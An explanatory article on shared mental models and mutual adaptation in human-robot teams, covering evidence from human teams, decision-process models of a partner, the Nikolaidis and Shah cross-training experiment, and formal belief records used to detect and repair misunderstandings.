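# Shared mental models and mutual adaptation in human-robot teams

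## What are shared mental models and mutual adaptation?

Two people are carrying a table that they have to turn to fit through a doorway. Either direction works as long as both turn the same way. Most pairs manage this with hardly a word. Each person has some idea of how the table will swing, how strong the other is and which of them will walk backwards, and each makes small corrections when the other does something unexpected. If a robot replaces one of them, it has no history with the remaining person, and that person cannot guess what the robot will do if they pull to the left.

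Human-robot teaming is the study of how people and robots work together. Much of the research is on robots that infer what a human partner is trying to do and adjust their own behaviour until the two converge, meaning that both follow compatible parts of one plan and can predict each other's next action. A shared mental model is the understanding that partners need to have in common, an idea that comes from psychologists' studies of expert human teams. Mutual adaptation is the process by which partners reach that understanding, with each changing strategy in response to the other.

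### Models of the task and of each other

A mental model is a person's or robot's internal representation of how a task, tool or teammate works, used to explain and predict. Human mental models are simplified and often wrong in places. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2023), a review of the theory, repeats an example from the psychologist Donald Norman of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than they need to. Their model of the calculator is inaccurate but still lets them do their sums. The review also distinguishes mental models from awareness of the present moment. For example, a person moving a table may be aware that it is halfway through a door, and can "run" a mental model of tables in general to predict that it will pivot if someone pushes one corner.

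A shared mental model is the overlap between teammates' mental models of the task and the team, which lets them predict one another's actions. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas introduced the idea in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate without talking. With Sharolyn Converse, they later divided it into four models. The task model covers procedures, such as tilting a table before turning it, and what can go wrong. The equipment model covers the tools and how they behave. The team model covers what the teammates are like, such as one having a bad shoulder. The team interaction model covers who does what and how they communicate, such as which carrier calls out the step. Later researchers often combine these into two, taskwork and teamwork.

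In a human-robot team, the person and the robot each need a model of the other. Andrews and colleagues object that robot designers sometimes describe a shared mental model as a component inside a single robot. An engineer can give a robot a detailed model of its partner, but that model is shared only if it matches what the partner actually thinks, and someone has to check that it does.

### Evidence from human teams

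To test whether shared mental models help, researchers have to measure how similar people's models are. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, gave soldiers 14 statements about their team's tasks and equipment and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how closely related the two statements were in each of the 91 possible pairs. The soldiers then did the same for 14 statements about how the team worked together. An algorithm called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network with the statements as nodes. The more two soldiers' networks overlap, the more similar their models are.

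The best-known laboratory experiment used ratings of the same kind. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation. Pairs with more similar models of the task and the team went on to work together better and perform better. The quality of their teamwork (coordination, cooperation and communication) accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance. Lim and Klein, however, describe the experiment as finding no significant direct relationship between similarity and performance. The lesson for robot designers is that matching a robot's model to its partner's helps only if the match changes how the robot behaves.

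Lim and Klein conducted their own study outside the laboratory, in the Singapore Army. They followed 71 combat teams of seven or eight conscripts, each with a sergeant. The army had assigned recruits to the teams at random. Lim and Klein measured everyone's mental models ten weeks after the teams formed, and three weeks later assessors scored each team on six military tasks. Similarity in taskwork models and similarity in teamwork models each predicted the scores.

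Two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones, provide overall estimates. The larger, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. Its scope is much broader than shared mental models. It also includes research on transactive memory, a team's knowledge of which member knows what, where the members' own knowledge is supposed to differ. The correlations below are with team performance, after correction for measurement error.

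| What researchers measured | Results pooled | Teams | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any form of team cognition | 60 | 3,512 | .38 |
| Similarity of members' mental models | 28 | 1,852 | .30 |
| Accuracy of members' mental models | 15 | 872 | .34 |
| Transactive memory | 26 | 1,510 | .44 |

The .38 is too high to be the effect of shared mental models alone, though people sometimes quote it that way, because it includes transactive memory, which raises it. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), a narrower analysis of 23 studies by the same two researchers, looked only at similarity and found a correlation of .33. That accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in performance between teams, which is a respectable effect. The correlations are smaller in the cases closest to the table. For similarity, the correlation was .25 when researchers used objective scores such as targets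 destroyed, against .37 for subjective ratings. Similarity and accuracy taken together correlated .25 with performance in teams that coordinate physical actions and .52 in project teams, although DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted the opposite order.

The results also depend on how the models are measured. In the narrower analysis, similar models had a weak link to how teams worked together (.22), and the link was close to zero (.05) in studies whose methods did not capture how members organised their knowledge. Similarity measured with those methods still predicted performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared models help only by improving teamwork. However, some of the subgroups contain only about three studies, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine-grained comparisons between methods.

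Most of this evidence is correlational, and the causation could run backwards, because teams that work well together may come to think alike. Training experiments help to settle the direction because the researcher decides who gets the training. In cross-training, team members learn each other's jobs by having them explained, watching them or doing them. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, found that rotating people through one another's positions worked in 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, then ran two computer-simulation experiments, with 45 and 49 teams, to test how the training affected people's models. In both, cross-training increased the overlap in members' models of team interaction, and this overlap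 was linked to better performance through better coordination. The two experiments gave different results on how deep the training had to be. Roboticists later borrowed the method and had a person and a robot swap roles.

The results from human teams may not carry over to robots. As of 2022, Andrews and colleagues had found no version of shared mental models for human-AI teams that was quantitatively linked to better team performance. One experiment they discuss compared only the robots' models and did not measure the human's. Another found that shared understanding was associated with better performance, but it relied on people's own ratings of how much understanding they shared with a virtual partner.

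### Agreeing and being wrong

Similarity measures how closely teammates' mental models match each other, while accuracy measures how closely they match a correct answer or an expert's model. If both carriers believe the doorway is ten centimetres wider than it is, they will coordinate their lift and turn but still drive a table leg into the frame. Lim and Klein quote Mathieu and colleagues on this point: "Similarity does not equal quality". A team with shared but mistaken priorities can coordinate well while pursuing the wrong goals, and because its members rarely clash, nothing prompts them to reconsider.

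For some problems, team members only need their mental models to be similar. Andrews and colleagues give the example of people passing on the right in hallways. Neither side is correct, and the rule works because everyone follows it. Such a rule is a convention, one of several workable joint solutions that succeeds only if both partners pick it. Turning the table clockwise is also a convention, but the width of the door is a fact that stays the same whether or not the partners agree about it.

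It is unclear whether the similarity or the accuracy of mental models matters more to a team's results. The pooled correlations of .30 and .34 are too close to separate. Sabella's 2000 dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, studied 45 three-person teams flying a helicopter simulation. It found that cross-training improved both the similarity and the accuracy of the teams' models, but that only accuracy predicted how well the teams coordinated. Sabella also co-authored the 2002 cross-training paper, whose first experiment had 45 teams. These are probably the same teams. If so, the two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the 2002 paper reports that shared models play a role in coordination, while the dissertation found no such role for similarity. A 2005 follow-up by Mathieu and colleagues, as Lim and Klein summarise it, suggests that the combination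 matters, since accuracy alone predicted nothing and the best teams had teamwork models that were both shared and good.

Measuring the accuracy of a mental model also requires someone to supply the correct answer. Lim and Klein used the averaged ratings of three army captains. The captains' taskwork models had an average similarity of .71, but their teamwork models averaged only .59, so the standard for an accurate teamwork model was a compromise between experts who partly disagreed. There is no objective measure of how people ought to work together that could settle such a disagreement.

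Current work on detecting misunderstandings faces the same problem. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) analysed the conversations of 20 pairs who had to find and photograph objects in a video game. They distinguish a contradiction, where one partner believes what the other denies, from a false belief, which conflicts with the known facts of the game. An observer can find contradictions by comparing the partners' beliefs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out that the observer needs an independent source of truth to tell a false belief from a correct one. A robot that checks only for disagreement with its partner will therefore miss every mistake they share.

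### Who adapts to whom

In one-way adaptation, only one side changes its behaviour to fit the other. Usually the robot adapts to the person. For example, if the person starts to turn a table clockwise, the robot follows. The person can also adapt to the robot, as when a worker learns the fixed routine of a factory arm. A robot that always follows is easy to work with, but if the person chooses a bad way to turn the table, the robot will help them turn it that way.

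In mutual adaptation, the human and the robot each change strategy in response to the other. In the table task, for example, the person starts turning the table anticlockwise and the robot pushes clockwise. The person may then switch direction, but if they don't, the robot does. The outcome depends on how willing the person is to switch, and roboticists have used this task to study how a robot can estimate that willingness.

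In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of human-AI collaboration, Tong (2026) calls a similar loop "co-adaptation". The person's model of the machine's abilities changes as they teach it, and the machine's model of the person's goals changes as it learns. Tong contrasts this with the position of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks designers should drop the language of teammates and build powerful tools that people control. The disagreement matters in practice because, under mutual adaptation, the robot changes what the person does. Whether that change counts as help depends a good deal on who decided that one way of turning the table was better.

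### States, actions, rewards and beliefs

To build such a robot, an engineer has to write the problem down in a form a computer can solve. The standard form is the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- States, written *s*, which describe the situation at one moment. Here there are two: the table is stuck, or it is through the door.
- Actions, written *a*. The robot can push clockwise or anticlockwise.
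- Transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.
- A reward function, R(s, a), the numerical score that the robot's planner maximises. It encodes what the designer or the learning process treats as success.

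A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where *t* is the step number and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In an invented example, each attempt to turn the table loses 1 point, getting it through the door earns 10, and γ is 1, so delay carries no extra penalty. The table moves only if both carriers push the same way, and this person pushes clockwise on 80 per cent of attempts, whatever happened before. On average, a robot that always pushes clockwise needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts and scores 10 − 1.25 = 8.75, while one that always pushes anticlockwise needs five attempts and scores 5. The planner therefore picks clockwise. This model includes the person's habits only in the transition probabilities, as if they were a property of the table, and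 does not treat the person as a decision-maker.

In a real doorway the robot does not know the person's habits in advance. A partially observable Markov decision process deals with this by allowing part of the state to be hidden. The robot then keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe, and updates it from what it can. Suppose there are two kinds of people, those who favour clockwise and push that way 80 per cent of the time, and those who favour anticlockwise and push clockwise only 20 per cent of the time. The robot starts at even odds and feels one clockwise push. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the partner favours clockwise becomes

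(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

A second clockwise push raises the belief to about 0.94, and an anticlockwise push after that lowers it back to 0.8. The policy now chooses actions based on beliefs instead of fully known states, so a planner can select a push to learn about the partner.

That belief, along with the assumed percentages behind it, is the robot's mental model of the person. It supports only one-way adaptation, in which the robot discovers the person's hidden but fixed preference and adapts to it. For mutual adaptation, the designer has to let that preference change in response to what the robot does.

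In the example, the robot is never uncertain about the reward. Suppose the designer decides that turning anticlockwise should earn 6 points instead of 10, because it leaves the robot's camera facing a wall. The robot now has a reason to steer its partner towards clockwise, and the partner's pushes cannot change the rewards. If a person prefers anticlockwise because of a bad shoulder, the model represents them only as someone who tends to push the wrong way. A designer can do better by having the robot infer the person's own goals as well, but must then decide which goals the robot can consider.

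### Task alignment and value alignment

Task alignment is agreement between human and robot on the goal and plan of a given task. A person and a robot have task alignment if they turn the table the same way and get it through the door. Value alignment is agreement between the robot's objectives and what people value, including in situations outside the task. It would cover what the robot does when a child runs into the hallway, or when the person says halfway through that their shoulder hurts and they would rather leave the table where it is.

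Experiments on human-robot teams mostly measure whether the partners converged, how quickly, and how well they then performed. People who live and work with robots will also care whether the robots' objectives match what people value. If a person and a robot have come to agree on how to do a task, how much does that show about whether the robot's objectives match those values once the task changes or ends?

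## Can a person and a robot learn one plan by switching roles?

In the table example, the designer supplied the robot's model of its partner by assuming two kinds of people and a percentage for each. In cross-training, the robot gets this model from its partner. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, designed a version for one person and one robot. They chose the form in which teammates do each other's jobs because they considered it the most effective in human teams.

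The test task was place-and-drill, in which a person puts screws into three positions on a workbench, in any order, and the robot drills each one. Some participants wanted to place all the screws from right to left and then have the robot drill them in the same order. Others wanted each screw drilled before they placed the next. A robot tuned to one of these preferences would work poorly with someone who had the other.

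### How the training works

The robot's mental model is a Markov decision process. The states are the possible arrangements of the workbench, and the robot's actions are to drill a particular screw or to wait. Only the person's actions are uncertain, so the transition probabilities T are the robot's predictions of what the person will do next. The policy is the robot's role. Before training, the designer sets T and the rewards R from what is known about the task, and a planner computes a first policy. The person and a virtual robot then repeat three steps.

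1. In the forward phase, each does their normal job. The robot drills according to its current policy, records what the person does in each state and updates T.
2. In the rotation phase, they swap. The person drills and the robot places the screws, picking each placement at random in the proportions given by T, so that it imitates the person as it has modelled them. Whenever the person takes drilling action *a* in state *s*, the reward for that action goes up by a fixed amount: R(s, a) becomes R(s, a) + r.
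3. The planner computes a new policy from the updated T and R.

The robot updates T by counting the person's actions. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the person will start with screw A or screw B, and represents this initial guess as two imaginary observations, one of each. If the person starts with A in three forward phases, the estimated probability of A becomes (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. With 20 imaginary observations, ten of each, it would be only 13/23, or 0.57. A designer who is more confident that a new worker will behave as expected should therefore use more imaginary observations.

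The size of r matters in a similar way. Suppose screw A is in place and the starting rewards favour waiting over drilling by 3 points. If r is 2, waiting still has the higher reward after one demonstration of immediate drilling, but drilling has the higher reward after two (ignoring any rewards that come later). Nikolaidis and Shah note that r has to be large enough, compared with the starting rewards, for the person's actions to change the policy.

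The designer sets the starting rewards and chooses r, and the person's demonstrations determine every change after that. The rule can only add reward, and it adds the same r for a slip of the hand as for a deliberate choice. It does not check whether the person's way of doing the task is a good one. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, later described cross-training as a "leader-assistant" arrangement, in which the robot's reward function is by definition the human's. The robot has to estimate that function, but it has no other goal.

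Nikolaidis and Shah defend this by citing research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams with more accurate but less similar ones. The pooled studies of human teams don't settle whether similarity is more important than accuracy, and that question would matter in a factory if the worker's preferred order was a bad one.

### Measuring whether the models match

After training, Nikolaidis and Shah took each participant through the arrangements of the workbench from start to finish. At each one, the participant chose their own placement and the drilling action they wanted from the robot. The similarity ratio is the number of these drilling actions that match the robot's policy, divided by the number of robot actions the task requires. If the task requires three robot actions and two of the participant's choices match the policy, the ratio is 0.67.

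This partly answers the objection that a robot's model is not shared until someone has checked it against the person's. But it compares what the person wants with what the robot will do. It would give a low score to a participant who wanted immediate drilling but correctly predicted that the robot would wait.

The entropy rate estimates how uncertain the robot is about the person's next move. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices left to make. Nikolaidis and Shah fix the policy to the robot actions that the person said they wanted, and use only the states on the person's preferred path through the task. The entropy rate is

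H(X) = −Σₛ μ(s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, π(s)) log T(s′ | s, π(s)).

The inner sum, with the minus sign, is the entropy of the next step from state *s*. It is zero when the robot is certain what the person will do and highest when every option is equally likely. The weight μ(s) is the long-run share of time the chain spends in state *s*, so states visited more often count more.

An invented version with two screws shows how it behaves. The person places A or B and then the other one, the robot drills both, and someone clears the bench for the next run. Each run has three steps, and only the choice of first screw is uncertain. At even odds that choice has an entropy of 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2, so the entropy rate is 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 bits per step. After three rounds that start with A, the robot's estimate for A is 0.8, as above. The entropy of the choice is then

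−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits,

which gives a rate of 0.24, a fall of 28 per cent. If the person starts with B in the fourth round, the estimate for A drops to 4/6 and the rate climbs back to 0.31.

A low entropy rate shows that the person is predictable, but it would be just as low for someone who always started with A and ignored the robot.

### The place-and-drill experiment

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT and asked each to describe, aloud and in writing, how they preferred to do the task. They then gave the robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with that preference, so that no pair began in agreement by chance. One randomly chosen group cross-trained with a virtual version of an industrial robot called Abbie. In the other group, the person always placed the screws and Abbie always drilled. The person rated each of Abbie's actions good, neutral or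 bad, worth +r, 0 or −r. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), learned from these ratings which action to take in each state. After three rounds of training, everyone did the task with the real Abbie.

Apart from the similarity ratio, the results are times in seconds and ratings of agreement from 1 to 5.

| Measure | People | Cross-training | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
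| Similarity ratio | 36 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Person and robot moving at once | 20 | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person idle | 20 | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot idle | 20 | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" | 36 | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| "Abbie is trustworthy" | 36 | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| "Abbie perceives accurately what my preferences are" | 36 | 4.16 | 2.76 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the evidence is weaker for the timings (p between 0.02 and 0.04) than for the others (p < 0.01). Both partners were moving at the same time, called concurrent motion, for 71 per cent longer after cross-training. Human idle time fell by about 29 per cent, based on the averages in the table. The paper reports a fall of 41 per cent, which MIT News repeated, but that figure is how much longer the reward group waited than the cross-trained group.

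The timings come from only 20 of the 36 people, the largest set of participants with the same preference. All 20 wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last. Nikolaidis and Shah restricted the comparison to them because a person who wants the robot to wait will produce little concurrent motion, however well the two work together. For the same reason, the experiment did not compare how quickly the groups finished the task. The restriction is reasonable, but the fluency results apply only to people who wanted to work at the same time as the robot.

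The entropy result uses a different subset, the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout. Among them, the entropy rate fell further in the cross-trained group (p = 0.04). The reward group's robot learned with Sarsa(λ), which does not use transition probabilities, so Nikolaidis and Shah calculated that robot's uncertainty only for comparison, and the robot did not act on it.

These results overlap, because much of the gain in all three kinds of measure probably comes from the cross-trained robot having learned the drilling order its partner wanted. The entropy calculation counts only states on the person's preferred path. If Abbie has not learned to drill straight away, the pair never reaches the state "A drilled, B placed", and the estimate for that state stays as uncertain as it was at the start. The entropy rate can therefore stay high because the robot has failed to learn, even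 if the person is perfectly consistent. Similarly, someone who wants to place screws while Abbie drills can't do so if Abbie is waiting.

Trust may explain some of the rest. Several people in the reward group stood back while the robot was moving, and some waited because they were unsure what it would do next. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that the cross-trained participants were confident enough to work while the robot moved.

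The groups did not differ significantly when participants rated whether they themselves were responsible for most of what the team did well, whether they were comfortable working close to Abbie, or whether they and Abbie "were working towards mutually agreed upon goals". With 36 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equal. Cross-training did have a large effect on whether participants thought Abbie understood their preferences. Of the survey questions, the one about goals came closest to measuring shared purpose, which the similarity ratio and the entropy rate can't measure because both are calculated from actions.

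A later analysis of the same task shows how little people's actions reveal about their reasons. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) used an algorithm to sort demonstrations from 18 people by the order of their actions. It found two types of people, those who wanted every screw in place before drilling began and those who wanted each screw drilled at once. A human expert labelled them "safe" and "efficient". "Safe" is the expert's interpretation, and the pattern could have other causes. One person might want Abbie to wait because a drill near their hand frightens them, and another because they like to finish one job before starting the next. Their demonstrations would produce the same rewards. If the factory then fitted a guard to the drill, the frightened person might be happy to speed up, but the robot's model would not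 predict this change.

### What fluency measures capture

Standard measures of fluency, or how smoothly partners fit their actions together, include concurrent motion, idle time and functional delay. Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, and it is negative if the actions overlap. Researchers still use these measures, as in the evaluation plan for *CoHRT* (2024), a system for human-robot teamwork, but they may not reflect what people experience as good teamwork.

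Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, describe earlier tests in which people watched a simulated human-robot team. Viewers' ratings of fluency were related to human idle time and functional delay, but not to concurrent activity or robot idle time. Viewers rated the team as more fluent when the human waited more, perhaps because they saw a chance to rest as a benefit. That would make the drop in human idle time in the place-and-drill task a doubtful sign of improvement.

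Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real person and robot, showing each set of three videos to about 50 people. Changes in human idle time made no difference to most of the ratings. Concurrent activity had the clearest effect. Viewers agreed more strongly that the team "worked fluently together" when both partners were active for 49 per cent of the time than when both were active for 28 per cent. These videos also differed in how long both partners were idle, so either the overlap or the shared idle time could be the cause. More overlap may not always be better. *Designing for Difference* (2025), another study of observers, found that people rated a moderately fluent robot above one that strictly alternated with the person, and suggests that too much fluency can seem dominant or intrusive.

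All of these judgements come from people watching videos. The place-and-drill participants worked with the robot themselves, and their ratings are better evidence than the seconds of overlap that they liked the cross-trained Abbie.

### Was it the role-switching that helped?

The two groups differed in what the robot could learn from the person, as well as in whether they swapped roles. A robot can learn from a bad rating that its action was wrong, but not which action would have been right, while a person who takes over the drilling shows it the right action. Nikolaidis and Shah acknowledge that the rotation phase resembles learning from demonstration, an established method in which a robot copies a human teacher. To isolate the effect of swapping, they would have needed a third group that showed Abbie the preferred order without swapping roles. Participants had written down their preferences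 before training, so a researcher could also have programmed those into Abbie and seen how well the pairs worked.

Shah gave MIT News a different explanation. She said that giving rewards passes information one way, whereas people who switch roles can learn what the robot is likely to do, and she credited the better performance to "adaptation on the person's side". That is plausible, and it is how cross-training is supposed to work in human teams. But the experiment did not measure how well people could predict Abbie's actions. Eight of the 36 participants changed their preference. They may have been adapting to the robot or just changing their minds.

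The 2013 paper presents cross-training as a "two-way mutual adaptation process", but later papers that Nikolaidis co-wrote describe it differently. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) lists it as one-way adaptation of the robot to the human. The later description fits the algorithm better. People can adapt during cross-training, and some do, but the robot's model has no variable for their willingness to change, and its planner cannot choose actions to influence it. In a table-carrying experiment reported in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 26 per cent of people who cross-trained adopted the robot's strategy, compared with 57 per cent of those whose robot modelled their willingness to change.

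People can also learn about a machine partner without taking its role. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people fly simulated surveillance missions alongside an AI-controlled aircraft. Some first read a six-page description of the AI, some had a practice round with it, and the rest had neither. Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner. Those who read the description adopted these strategies fastest but became too cautious to score highly. Those who practised learned much of the same information by watching and were more willing to experiment, but reported a weaker understanding of how the AI worked internally. Swapping roles might add something to either method, but the researchers did not test this.

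Switching roles during real work differs from switching in training. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied 21 chess players who shared each move with an AI. One partner named the type of piece and the other chose the move, and the player could switch roles every turn. Players made weaker moves after switching. They may have switched because they were already struggling with the position, so the result doesn't show that switching caused the weaker moves. But it also doesn't support the idea that switching roles helps whenever it happens.

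### When people change the plan

A cross-trained robot has learned what one person did over a few rounds, but that person may later do something different. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues reexamined six trials from the place-and-drill data in which people switched strategy or the work was otherwise inconsistent.

In the clearest case, a woman trained with the order C-B-A but unknowingly placed the screws in the order A-B-C when working with the real robot, and the entropy rate rose sharply. Another participant kept to A-C-B for two rounds, then switched to C-A-B in the third to see how the system would handle two preferences, and the rate rose again. A third participant changed the order in the last training round and went back to the original order for the real task, and the rate rose and then fell.

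The other three cases are less clear. One person used a new order in the final training round and yet another with the real robot, but the entropy rate still ended slightly below its level after the first round. Another, in the reward group, changed order in the second round, and the rate barely moved. The robot was still so uncertain that the change could do little to reduce its confidence, and it had not learned to drill after each placement, so the pair never reached most of the states that count toward the rate. In the real task, this participant waited for Abbie to drill, then gave up and placed all the screws. In the last case, the person was consistent throughout, but the robot never fully learned their preference, and the entropy rate fell more slowly than it did for a pair that had converged.

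The six cases were picked out afterwards, and Nikolaidis and colleagues claim no statistical significance for them. Every rise they saw in the entropy rate coincided with a change or inconsistency in the person's actions, but some changes produced no rise, so a robot that relied on the rate as an alarm would miss them. The researchers propose using it as one part of a risk estimate. After a sudden jump, the robot could slow down or keep further from the person's hands.

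Slowing down would make a surprise safer, but the robot would still need to know what to do next. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues tested how its policy handles surprises in simulation, by replaying people's placements and replacing a growing share of them with random ones. When the simulated person stuck to the demonstrated order, the cross-trained policy did about as well as one that drew on demonstrations from everyone of the same type. As deviations increased, the cross-trained policy earned less reward while the other held steady. In a 2014 master's thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, Nikolaidis therefore concludes that cross-trained policies are not robust to changes in a person's behaviour after training. This is because the reward rule raises R(s, a) only in states where the person demonstrated something, so a screw in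 an unexpected hole can leave the robot with only the designer's original guesses to go on.

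## How do teammates notice that their understandings have diverged?

When a person departs from the routine they taught a cross-trained robot, the robot's entropy rate may rise, but the robot cannot tell the reason from that alone. The person may have changed their mind, made a slip or noticed something the robot's sensors missed. To distinguish these cases, the robot needs a record of what each teammate knows and is trying to do, in a form it can compare with events.

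### Writing the model down

Researchers at Tufts, Kansas State and Vanderbilt universities published a detailed design for such a record in 2017. They thought cross-training would be hard to use in larger teams, or in surroundings that nobody fully understands beforehand. Their example was a stadium where paramedics and robots treat people exposed to a biological agent. In their design, the shared mental model consists of five kinds of statements in formal logic.

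| What the record holds | Example for two people carrying a table |
|---|---|
| What each teammate can do, can perceive and tends to do | The one walking backwards cannot see the doorway |
| Present states: beliefs, goals, plans, workload, tiredness | She believes the doorway is clear |
| Obligations, permissions and who gives orders | He must stop when she says so |
| Types of activity and equipment | A strap is something to lift with |
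| Roles in the team | He calls out the steps |

Rules keep the record up to date. If a robot sees a paramedic at the gate, it adds the statement that the paramedic is at the gate. Another rule covers speech:

Said(B, φ) and Heard(A, φ) and InTeam(B, A's team) → Believes(A, φ).

If teammate A hears teammate B say something, A is taken to believe it. This rule assumes that teammates tell the truth, and it also applies to overheard remarks. When one teammate proposes a goal and another accepts it, the record shows that both believe the second now has that goal. The robot estimates task progress from subtasks, so a paramedic who has treated two of three victims is counted as two-thirds done. It estimates workload from signs such as heart rate and slow replies, and may take over a task from someone who is overloaded.

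If half of a human team learns that a room has collapsed, each of them has to remember the fact and which teammates know it. Robots can instead share a single data store, which holds the fact once, along with a list of the people who haven't heard it. If a robot loses radio contact, its copy of the store may conflict with the others when it reconnects, and the software has to resolve the conflict, for example by keeping the newer entry. People can't connect to the store, so the robots have to talk to them or watch what they do.

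Robots can use a record of a teammate's beliefs even when they can't contact that teammate. Suppose a paramedic who is out of contact needs a medical kit. Two robots carry kits but, as far as the record shows, the paramedic knows only about the kit on the more distant robot. The robots can therefore predict that the paramedic will walk towards that robot, send it to meet the paramedic, and use the nearer robot's kit elsewhere.

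The designer writes the rules and the team's common goals. A robot must adopt a superior's plan unless the plan conflicts with a common goal, so the robot has a reason to refuse some orders but no way to question the common goals.

### Two robots with one record

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), Gervits, Thurston and colleagues built much of the 2017 design, which had existed only in parts, into two simulated robots and tested it with people. Each participant stood in a virtual-reality room and played an astronaut orbiting Mars. Their main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map, using coordinates that a rover announced once a minute. Meanwhile, some of the spacecraft's 72 fuel tubes kept getting damaged. The participant had to switch off each damaged tube, wait for a robot to repair it, and then switch it back on. The robots patrolled three wings on their own and took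 spoken orders.

Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people to work with two robots and analysed data from 26 of them, 13 in each of two conditions. In one condition the robots shared a single store of beliefs, and in the other each robot had its own. The robots could not talk to each other, but participants in both conditions could tell one robot what the other was doing. The last column below gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation between teams explained by the difference in conditions.

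| Measure | Shared store | Separate stores | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (map accuracy × duration) | 9.51 | 5.60 | .30 |
| Time the team kept the task going | 689 s | 516 s | .31 |
| Map accuracy | 81% | 63% | .20 |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 54% | 35% | .35 |
| Average time to repair a tube | 138 s | 160 s | .09 (not significant) |
| Participant's rated workload | 4.12 | 4.24 | .01 (not significant) |

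These large effects arose because, with separate stores, the robots' beliefs about each other's location were often out of date. Each robot moved on to the next wing that, according to its beliefs, did not contain the other, so both ended up in the same wing, and each move between wings took about 30 seconds. Participants could have prevented this by passing on updates, but they were busy and mostly didn't.

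The sample is small, and the researchers dropped eight people for very short runs or for scoring nothing on the map. The experiment compared those same outcomes, so the exclusions could have changed the size of the effect. A bigger limitation is that the shared store held nothing about what the participant knew or wanted. The experiment shows that two robots coordinate better with a shared store than with separate ones, and that their human partner benefits. Gervits and colleagues suggest that the participants' understanding also became closer to the robots', because either robot could answer questions for both. They did not measure this, and participants rated their own situation awareness no higher with the shared store.

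### A trolley behind the door

The harder case is a mismatch between the robot's record and a person's beliefs. Suppose a person and a robot have put their table down outside a doorway and agreed to turn it clockwise. While the person is away fetching gloves, a colleague parks a trolley just inside the door, where the table will swing, and turns off a radio. The robot sees both events.

| | What the robot has observed | What its record says the person believes |
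|---|---|---|
| Trolley inside the door | Yes | No |
| Radio | Off | On |
| Agreed direction | Clockwise | Clockwise |

The robot can find and repair the mismatch in four steps.

1. It compares the two columns. The person was out of sight of the door when the trolley arrived, so nothing has updated their belief, and two rows differ.
2. It checks whether each difference matters, by predicting what the person will do given what they believe. They will push clockwise, into the trolley. The radio affects nobody's plan, so the robot ignores it.
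3. It checks whether the person will find out anyway. They will be walking backwards through the door, so they probably won't see the trolley in time.
4. It tells them: "There's a trolley behind you, so let's turn anticlockwise." The person answers, "Anticlockwise, okay", and the robot updates both columns.

The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) communicates only the facts needed to stop a person's false belief from spoiling the plan. It leaves out facts that it predicts the person will see for themselves.

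The person's actions can also reveal a mismatch. If the colleague has already mentioned the trolley, the person may come back and push anticlockwise straight away. The robot expected the opposite based on its record, so the push is evidence that the record is out of date. A robot that assumed its record was right would treat the push as a mistake and resist it.

### How speakers confirm that they understand each other

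The fourth step depends on the person's reply. Common ground is psychologists' term for the beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know they share. They add to it through grounding, the process of confirming that they understand each other. One speaker says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood by saying "okay", asking a question or doing the right thing next. If the evidence is poor, one of them tries to repair the misunderstanding.

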